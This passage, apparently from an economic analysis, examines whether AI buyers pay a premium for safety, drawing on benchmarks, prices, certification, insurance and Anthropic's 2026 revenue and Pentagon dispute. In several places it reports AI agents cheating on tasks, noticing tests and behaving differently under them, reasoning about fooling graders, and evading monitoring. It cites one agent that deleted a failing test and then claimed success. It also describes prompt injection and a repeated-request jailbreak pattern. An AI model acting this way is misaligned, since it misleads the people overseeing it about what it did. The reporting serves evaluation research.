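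The ranking also depends on what the testers measure. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, failing within 15 attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3%. A bank whose agent reads documents from strangers might reasonably choose Gemini for its resistance to these attacks and accept more cheating.

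Other tests of cheating give different rankings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and a Claude model had the lowest cheating rate, at 0%. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model. Those studies used older models, so they provide little evidence about how Fable 5.2 compares with Astra, but they suggest that neither company has a settled lead.

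Testers struggle to recognise when a model is cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that they usually rely on human inspectors or another AI model, both of which make mistakes. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when a model uses one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions, and treats the results as lower bounds on cheating because the monitor can miss cases.

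Buyers also need to know who pays the tester. Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises comparisons with "peer models" to the kind of company that the tracker ranks. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. But outsiders cannot fully check its work because it keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them.

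Non-profit testers can also have ties to AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unconditional donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% from the same kind of donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to such ties across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 testing and research organisations. Its follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in the forum's independence standard. It argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, for instance, and that a tester may soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic and does not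 identify a result that money changed, but the worry about access applies even to a tester that takes no money.

### When a model notices the test

A test measures a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason explicitly about how to fool the grader.

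The effect on a published score is easy to work out:

measured rate = a × v + (1 − a) × u

a is the share of test runs in which the model notices the test, v is how often it cheats when it notices, and u is how often it cheats when it does not. Suppose two models both cheat in 10% of real tasks and never cheat when they notice a test. The first notices 90% of tests and scores 1%. The second notices 20% and scores 8%. The first looks eight times more honest, although a customer would find no difference between them.

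More capable models are probably better at noticing that they are being tested, so test results may be least accurate for the models that businesses trust with the most important work. A developer can also get a low score with a model that behaves well only under test, which makes the score a poor signal of trustworthiness. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that recognises an artificial puzzle may take shortcuts that it would avoid in a customer's live system. Buyers cannot tell from Gray Swan's published rates how much of the gap between Astra and its rivals comes from either effect.

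Buyers can partly check whether models are trustworthy by looking at records of real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted all the tests. Because the sessions weren't staged, the agents had little reason to suspect they were being tested. Comparing developers this way is harder because their customers set different tasks and few businesses will share their records.

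### Certification

A company seeking certification pays an auditor to check it against a published standard. Buyers can easily see whether the company passed, but how useful that is depends on what the auditor examined.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AWS obtained certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Auditors look for policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting problems, but they do not measure how often a model makes up an applicant's income. A careless developer with good paperwork could pass at a similar cost to a careful one, so buyers can use the certificate to exclude disorganised suppliers but not to rank the leading ones. Cloud platforms' security approvals also cover the platform's defences more than the model's judgement.

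AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes closer to measuring behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance, introduced it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society, and it requires technical tests of the agent as well as an audit of the company's controls. The certificate applies to a particular agent with its own instructions and safeguards, so a bank could learn something useful about its software firm's loan assistant but much less about the underlying model. The start-up also earns more if more companies seek certificates, although an insurer that must pay claims has a reason to insist on strict tests.

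In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in which independent certifiers would assess how a system affects people after a business deploys it, and would require evidence of benefit as well as the absence of harm. They think investors would use such a certificate. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

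Experience in other industries gives the proposal some support. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that hygiene grades moved diners towards cleaner restaurants and that buyers pay considerably more for quality that a credible outsider has verified. They also note that public report cards for healthcare led some providers to select patients by risk. An AI supplier could similarly protect its certificate by declining difficult cases. Gathering data for an outcome-based certificate would also take time, and developers may replace a model before the certifier has finished. No certifier yet runs the full proposed scheme, so its effect on prices is unknown.

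### Indemnities and warranties

An indemnity costs the developer nothing until someone makes a claim, and nobody needs to inspect the model beforehand. In principle, it could be a very good signal of trustworthiness, because a developer whose model makes more mistakes would pay more.

The promise shows that a model is safer only if it covers the buyer's whole loss from each error, which is $40 in the example. Suppose a developer offers the business $20 for every harmful error. A buyer who takes the offer as proof of the safer model would pay $140,000 a year more for it, made up of $80,000 for the errors avoided and $60,000 for the expected payments on the remaining 3,000. The standard model's developer could make the same offer, pay out $100,000 on its 5,000 errors and keep $40,000. If the promise were $40 an error, the buyer would pay $200,000 more, but the standard model's developer would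 also pay out $200,000 and gain nothing by making the same offer.

Developers offer much less than that. Anthropic's liability cap would limit most claims to $50,000 in this example. Its copyright promise does not cover misread payslips, and it does little to distinguish Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make copyright promises too. A buyer who sees "indemnified" in a sales document could easily assume the contract gives wider protection than it does.

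Developers have understandable reasons for refusing to offer full cover. It would cost even the safer developer $120,000 a year for a customer who pays $50,000, so the developer would have to multiply its price. The customer would also have less reason to check outputs, and they would argue over whether the model or the customer's instructions caused each error. A narrower warranty, for a task with a clear right answer, would avoid some of those arguments, but a small developer could still honour it only up to the amount of money it has.

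### Insurance

An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. If insurers priced policies by model, they would charge the buyer in the example $80,000 a year less for using the safer model, because they would expect $120,000 in yearly claims from it and $200,000 from the standard one. The buyer could learn from the discount what the safer model was worth without testing anything.

An insurer needs a long record of claims for each model to offer that discount, but developers replace models too quickly for one to build up. The insurer would have to rely on the same questionnaires, certificates and outside tests as everyone else, and would make the same mistakes. An agent may also be insured only because its policy has a low limit or a long list of exclusions. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers,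 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

The largest risks are the hardest to insure because one fault can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about $10 million in claims and will rarely face more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and their losses would all come from a single shared fault, the expected claims are still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. A premium could therefore reflect how often a model misreads loan files, but it would be a poor guide to how well a developer prevents the disasters that safety-oriented developers say they worry about most.

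## What prices, usage and surveys show about a safety premium

A high price is weak evidence that buyers pay for safety, because they may be paying only for the model's ability. A bank that spends $1.08 on a loan memo might value the model's caution, its skill with accounts, or both. To find a safety premium, a researcher has to compare models that are equally capable but differ in safety.

### Separating safety from capability

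With data on enough models, a regression can make that comparison:

log price = a + b × capability + g × measured safety + error

Capability and measured safety are test scores, and a is a constant. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, b is roughly the fractional change in price for an extra point of capability, and g is roughly the fractional change for an extra point of safety when capability stays the same. For example, if a point of safety means one percentage point less cheating and g is 0.02, a model that cheats five percentage points less often than an equally capable rival costs about 10% more. If g is zero, prices contain no safety premium.

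It is hard to estimate g reliably. Capable models tend to make fewer mistakes, so if the capability score is inaccurate, g will include some of what buyers pay for capability. A noisy safety score usually pushes g towards zero. A safer model may also cost more to run, in which case g partly reflects the developer's costs. And a developer might charge the same as its rivals and gain customers instead, which an equation for price would not capture.

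*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar equation without the safety term. It used the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API, and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One extra point of capability was associated with a 3.9% higher input price, but capability alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. The fullest version of the equation, which also included each model's developer, age and technical features, explained about 61%.

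The remaining 39% could come from speed or habit as easily as from trust. The term for each developer would capture most of the effect of its reputation for safety, along with the effects of its sales force, its skill at coding and everything else its models have in common. Even if Anthropic earned a large premium, this regression could not show that safety was the reason.

The largest price gap in the study is between open-weight and closed models, with open-weight models costing about 87% less at the same capability score. At that discount, the bank's loan memo would cost 14 cents. Yet open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss differences in ability, or that users may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or more limited support.

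The second explanation would be a kind of trust premium, but OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic would all earn it because they all sell closed models, so it wouldn't reward any of them for being more careful than the others. Part of the gap also comes from competition among hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for customers. More than 20 may offer the same model, and they undercut one another.

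Those hosts could provide a cleaner test. When several of them run the same open-weight model, its capability is nearly identical across hosts, but the hosts differ in nationality and in how they handle customers' data. Their prices also vary widely. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged significantly more, but found no significant link between price and the other performance measures they tested. OpenRouter also lists hosts' data-retention policies, so a researcher could use the same method to estimate what its users pay for stricter data handling.

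### What comparable models cost now

Current list prices show little sign of a premium for measured safety. The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices per million tokens alongside Gray Swan's cheating rates. The Opus 5.5 price comes from Sacra. The memo column uses the same token counts as the bank's earlier loan file.

| Model | Input | Output | One loan memo | Runs in which the model cheated |
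|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.08 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $1.08 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.54 | 4.1% |

Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 but cheated equally often. Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2 but cheated about a fifth as often. In both comparisons, price matches the developer's ranking of its models by ability and does not reflect the cheating rate.

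However, three models are far too few to estimate g. Fable 5.2 and Astra also went on sale before Gray Swan published its results, so neither price could reflect them. The real bills may differ too, because models split text into tokens differently, and one that reasons longer before answering produces more tokens and costs more per memo.

Closed models' prices are also slow to reflect what buyers learn. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models' prices on OpenRouter changed in only 1.8% of weekly observations, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. New versions often launched at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If buyers learned that a model was unusually trustworthy, its sales would probably respond before its price did.

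### How OpenRouter's users respond to prices

Usage data show whether customers stay with an expensive model when a cheaper one is available. *Demand for LLMs* followed 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. During that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but customers still used Claude more.

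On those figures, many users paid more than twice as much for a model with a lower score. The study suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, or that users preferred its brand or how coding tools had adapted to it. Google had also limited developers' use of the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some may have had to stay with Claude.

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at about 50% in early 2025, and programmers there widely preferred its models until August. Then xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as fast and cheap, and took the lead in programming. If programmers had been paying Anthropic for trust, xAI should have found them harder to win over.

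A larger study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Taken literally, this would mean that price hardly matters, since a developer could double its price and lose only 3% to 5% of its traffic.

Developers shouldn't count on that, because the figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides much of the effect of their price. Demirer and colleagues found that this error can roughly halve the estimated price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. Their estimate was −0.55 without allowing for differences between models, −1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and −1.11 in their preferred version.

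An elasticity of −1.11 means that a host that raises its price by 10% processes about 10% fewer tokens. That is a small drop, given that other hosts offer the same model, but the estimate covers only the short run. It also includes users whose host is chosen by OpenRouter's software, partly on price. The estimate uses only open-weight models, because closed models cost nearly the same on every host, so it doesn't directly measure how many customers Anthropic would lose by charging 10% more for Claude.

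Aubakirova and colleagues have no measure of trust in their data, and they acknowledge that enterprise use largely falls outside their sample. They still describe Claude Sonnet 4, which cost users about $1.94 per million tokens, as a sign that enterprises are insensitive to price "for trusted frontier models". They work for OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the traffic it handles, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

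The study's figures on loyalty are more useful. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. According to the study, these users stayed because the model was the first to solve a problem they had, and they then built their systems around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about the same share of its June starters, so high retention was not unique to Anthropic, the developer with the strongest safety branding.

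Spending by type of work also fits poorly with the idea that buyers pay for trust where mistakes cost most. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and 16 cents for legal work. A lawyer's mistake usually costs more than a marketer's, so under the break-even formula, legal users would pay more if error rates and token prices were similar.

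The legal figure may include a lot of simple sorting and searching that a cheap model does well. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that legal use was cheap, but that health and finance work cost more than the median of 73 cents per million tokens. They attribute the higher cost to demand for accuracy and reliability, but it could just as well mean that the work needs a more capable model.

### What happens to a premium when rivals arrive

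*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) examines how long high prices last, using the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026 and 62 earlier prices going back to 2020. Prices halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but flagship prices did not fall steadily.

Stable flagship prices are less encouraging for a developer at the top of the market than they look, because the stability is partly a product of how the tier is defined. The flagship tier includes only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below $5 moves to another tier and no longer affects flagship prices. Claude Opus 5.5, at $4, would not qualify.

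Du's evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is more informative. In late 2024, the reasoning models in the sample cost about 19 times as much as other models. In early 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Reasoning models in that quarter's sample cost about half as much as the others. They cost 23 times as much in the next quarter, when the sample again included a $10 model.

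The quarterly samples are small, and the swings partly reflect which models they contain. Still, Du reasonably infers from R1's price that market power had kept reasoning expensive. A cheaper rival could erode a safety premium in the same way if it could show equally good results. But a safety premium might last longer than the reasoning premium did, because a buyer can see within minutes that a new model reasons well but may need to check thousands of outputs to see that it rarely errs.

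Du also scored developers on quality relative to price, and OpenAI scored three times as high as Anthropic. This gap does not necessarily show a large Anthropic premium, because the method assumes that a model twice as good should cost twice as much. Demirer and colleagues found that prices rise much faster than scores near the top, so any developer that sells mostly high-end models will look expensive by this measure.

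### Developers and large enterprises

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of model use. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers. Programming accounts for nearly half of their tokens, and role-play is one of the next largest uses. Customers can change models by editing a line of code and see prices side by side on the marketplace.

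A bank takes longer to switch AI suppliers because its security staff must approve the new one, its lawyers must read the terms, and its engineers must retest the loan system. If the bank has already committed to spending a certain amount on a cloud platform, a small difference in token prices can also matter less. A bank might keep paying a high price for any of these reasons without believing that its model is safer.

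Data on larger buyers do show that they are less sensitive to price. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) compares OpenRouter with a panel of enterprises that spend about $20 billion a year on cloud services. Its prices are what customers paid per token after discounts such as caching.

| Period | OpenRouter | Enterprises on cloud platforms |
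|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | down 44% | down about 20% |
| Early 2026 | down about 15% by the end of March | no meaningful change |

The enterprises also moved more of their work to high-end models in 2026, although cheaper ones were available on the same platforms. YipitData concludes that reliability, performance, governance and trust in the vendor matter more to these buyers than the lowest price. But its data cover only what enterprises bought, so a company that switched to a better model because it writes better code would look the same as one that switched because it trusts the developer.

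Established suppliers also benefit from firms' habits. Using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, so the figures probably understate how often firms mixed developers.

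### Anthropic's boom and slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's results cover far more enterprise spending than OpenRouter's. Sacra takes these figures from its stock-market filings:

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | not given | not given |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

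In the spring, Anthropic seemed to have strong pricing power, which is the ability to raise prices, or hold them while rivals cut theirs, without losing many customers. The number of customers spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* treats this concentration of large customers as a sign of pricing power. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

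These figures show that businesses wanted more Claude, but not that they would have paid more for each token. A few months earlier, Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus model by 67%, according to YipitData. Much of the growth came from existing customers. By September, each dollar of spending from a year earlier had typically grown to about nine dollars, which is more than any plausible price increase could explain. Heavier use by agents is a more likely reason.

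Customers in YipitData's enterprise panel shifted towards expensive models while prices held steady, which is better evidence of pricing power. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, adds that many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly had no long-term contract. They kept buying by choice, but they could also leave quickly. In June, Axios was already reporting complaints about AI bills, including from one critic who considered some open-weight models as good "without the price tag".

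Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the amended filing that growth then slowed sharply. Some slowdown in percentage growth was inevitable after revenue had more than doubled in the previous three months, but Anthropic also added $1.4 billion less revenue in the third quarter than in the second.

Price cuts explain a small part of this. Anthropic estimated that they reduced revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Adding that back raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%. The estimate is also weak evidence of how customers responded, because lower prices may have brought in extra use that offset some of the loss. The cuts do show that Anthropic was unwilling, or felt unable, to keep its old prices. It later launched Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1.

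Capability is the most obvious explanation for both swings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the weak quarter mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several Opus releases, he writes, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. In mid-August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra likewise describes companies that use both suppliers and, as new models are released, move work to whichever supplier has the better one.

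Trust may have played some part. Mowshowitz also mentions concern about Anthropic's retention of Fable customers' data. Opus 5, one of the models users disliked, did much worse than its successor in Gray Swan's later cheating tests. Customers who left Opus 5 might have been reacting to poor work, dishonest work or both, so Anthropic's revenue has the same measurement problem as the regression.

The timing still suggests that capability drove growth more than safety did. Anthropic presented itself as a safety-oriented developer throughout the year, so its positioning cannot explain why growth was much faster in one quarter than in the next, but the relative quality of its models did change. A safety premium might explain why revenue still rose by 47% in a bad quarter, but so might the difficulty of switching, the general growth of AI use, or customers having budgeted for Claude months before.

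Investors are betting that the pricing power will last. Peterson calculates that Anthropic would need yearly revenue of $386 billion in ten years to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, even if it kept 40% of revenue as cash and investors accepted a 10% return. With a 25% cash margin and a 15% return, it would need $1.47 trillion. Keeping 40% would require considerable pricing power, but the valuation doesn't show whether investors expect that power to come from trust, capability or size.

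### What individuals pay for trust

Experiments can hold capability fixed, which is rarely possible with market data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people played an online shopping game. They could earn more by using an AI assistant, but it needed their personal data, and a leak would let an automated seller offer them a worse deal later. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same financial risk from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

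When people knew the odds, about half used the assistant, whether the risk was a data leak or a surcharge. When the odds were vague, significantly fewer people used it if their data could leak. A supplier that can state its risks precisely might therefore win customers even if those risks are no smaller than its rivals'.

The researchers then asked participants how much they would pay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round. Each person named a maximum price, and the computer drew a price at random. Anyone whose maximum was at least that high bought the label at the drawn price. Under this rule, people do best by naming what the label is worth to them, because a lower bid can make them miss a price they would have accepted and a higher one can make them overpay.

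If a leak has a 30% chance of costing 20 coins, for example, preventing it is worth 6 coins to someone who cares only about the money. On average, participants bid more than the researchers calculated the label was worth. This is the best evidence here that people will pay for a trust attribute by itself, because the bids were binding and the label did not make the AI more capable.

The label was also always accurate, unlike any real certificate, and the sums were small, at 50 coins to the dollar. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for better privacy. A bank's purchasing department differs even more from the experiment's participants because it spends the bank's money, negotiates terms and answers to regulators. Any of these differences could make it pay more or less than an individual would.

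*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated how far they would let an AI agent take over nine tasks, from booking travel to managing money. People who trusted the agent more wanted to hand over more of the task. Concern about privacy varied a lot, but it did not predict delegation once the researchers controlled for other factors.

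Trust could therefore lead people to give AI more work, which would raise revenue under metered pricing even if the price per token stayed the same. But people who are willing to delegate to an agent may not be willing to pay extra for it. Someone who trusts two agents to book a flight might still choose the cheaper one. The survey also recorded attitudes to imagined tasks, so nobody had to pay for the agent they said they trusted.

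### What enterprise buyers say and what they pay

Demirer and colleagues note that most research on how enterprises buy AI relies on surveys. They cite one by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that invests in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that enterprise spending on model APIs had reached $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025, up from $3.5 billion when the year began. Menlo benefits if readers believe enterprises are choosing Claude, so billing records are a useful check on its findings on market shares and buyers' motives.

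Even a neutral survey can exaggerate demand for safety. Managers can tell an interviewer that safety is very important without having to spend anything on it, and few would say the opposite. They may also mean different things by "safety", such as protection from hackers or accurate answers. And a buyer can honestly rank safety above cost without paying a premium for it. For example, if a bank rejects any model that fails its security review, but all the leading models pass, it will choose between them on performance and price.

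A better survey question would make buyers weigh price against safety. A surveyor could offer the bank two equally capable models, one that makes a bad error in 0.5% of loan files at $1.08 a file and one that does so in 0.3% at $1.50. The safer model would save the bank about $2 a file even with loan officers checking the work, so the bank should accept the extra 42 cents. By varying the price and the error rate across many buyers, the surveyor could estimate g without waiting for suitable pairs of models to reach the market. The answers would still be hypothetical, and buyers often spend less than they say they would.

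Payment records avoid that problem but usually don't include the reason for a purchase. Ramp's data show that more businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI in April 2026, and YipitData's show large companies moving to expensive models. Neither dataset distinguishes customers who bought Claude for its safety from those who bought it for its coding ability.

The 10% surcharge that Anthropic and OpenAI add for regional processing is closer to a premium for trust. Customers get the same model either way, so the surcharge pays only for data handling. Some customers may need regional processing because of a law or a contract with their own clients, but their spending still reflects demand for a trust attribute. Both companies charge the same, however, so the surcharge is not a premium for the more safety-oriented developer.

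## When safety rules win or lose customers

When a developer's rule blocks a sale, outsiders often know which customer it lost and sometimes how much the contract was worth. The same rule may lead other customers to trust the developer more and buy more from it, which would be a trust gain. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, a developer comes out ahead when:

rise in other sales caused by the rule > sales lost to the rule ÷ all other sales

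A developer that gives up a $100 million contract and has $10 billion of other revenue can make up the loss if that other revenue rises by just 1%. Nobody outside Anthropic could detect a 1% effect in its accounts, because its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. A developer can therefore easily claim that trust increased its revenue, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

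### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two sides later fell out over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

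In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to national security. Besides affecting Anthropic's own contract, the label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

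The government's concern is that an army that builds a model into its operations depends on the company that can change the model. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes appeals judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Eastman (2026), in the sympathetic commentary *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, argues more broadly that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Supporters can add that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that nobody elected Anthropic to add more limits.

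Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down because he feared the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In court, the company argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could also have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a danger to the country.

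The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals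 court to rehear the case.

The direct loss was small. Even if the Pentagon would have paid the whole $200 million in the first nine months of 2026, that would have been 0.6% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the period. Any lost sales to defence contractors are harder to estimate. A contractor may still use Claude for civilian projects, but it might prefer one model for everything and choose a supplier the Pentagon accepts.

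Rivals took over much of the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said the contract limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). That phrase is consistent with the government's worry about dependence, but using several suppliers would have addressed the worry even if Anthropic had remained one of them. Anthropic's refusal at most changed whose model the military used and on what terms, and did not keep AI out of military work.

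Some other customers appear to have hesitated. In March, Anthropic executives told the court that customers had backed out of talks or asked for new terms, although the company had a reason to stress its losses while it was asking a judge for help. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. That warning doesn't show that many customers left.

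Businesses as a whole did not leave Anthropic. In February, 500 customers were spending more than $1 million a year, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports nearly 2,000 in the October filing. But Claude was also improving at coding and agents were using more tokens, so these figures cannot show that Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon won it any customers.

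The best sign that Anthropic gained trust comes from consumers. On the weekend after Trump's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. Some people probably downloaded it because they admired Anthropic's refusal, but others may have just seen the company in the news, and downloading a free app takes little commitment. A gain in trust among businesses has been asserted but not shown.

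A bank might even draw the same lesson from the case as the Pentagon. A developer that holds firm on its rules is more predictable in one way, because a powerful customer cannot easily make it relax them. But the bank would have less power than the developer in any later disagreement about what Claude may do with its loan files.

### Keeping customers' data to catch misuse

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping all prompts to the models and their answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that this changed the terms only for organisations with zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store what customers send or receive. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, warned that these organisations could not opt out.

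Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, at least one of 300 will get through about 95% of the time. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern.

The rule therefore created a conflict between two trust attributes, prevention of wider harm and data handling. Anthropic limited access to a small group of approved reviewers, who could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. But Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, notes that flagged content could be kept for up to two years. A bank that had promised its customers that no AI supplier would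 store their payslips could not use Fable 5 without breaking that promise.

Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own cloud customers, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days. Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, reports that the block covered internal use through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but staff could still use other Claude models with zero retention. Anthropic lost only part of the sale. At later list prices, the bank's loan memo costs $1.35 on Fable 5.1 and 54 cents on Opus 5.5, so a customer that switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 still pays Anthropic 40% as much.

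Other customers may not have bought the models at all. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing the data would break privacy requirements, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is probably too sweeping, since the GDPR allows companies to keep data for a limited time if they have a lawful reason. But a compliance department might still refuse to spend months working out whether Anthropic's reason qualified.

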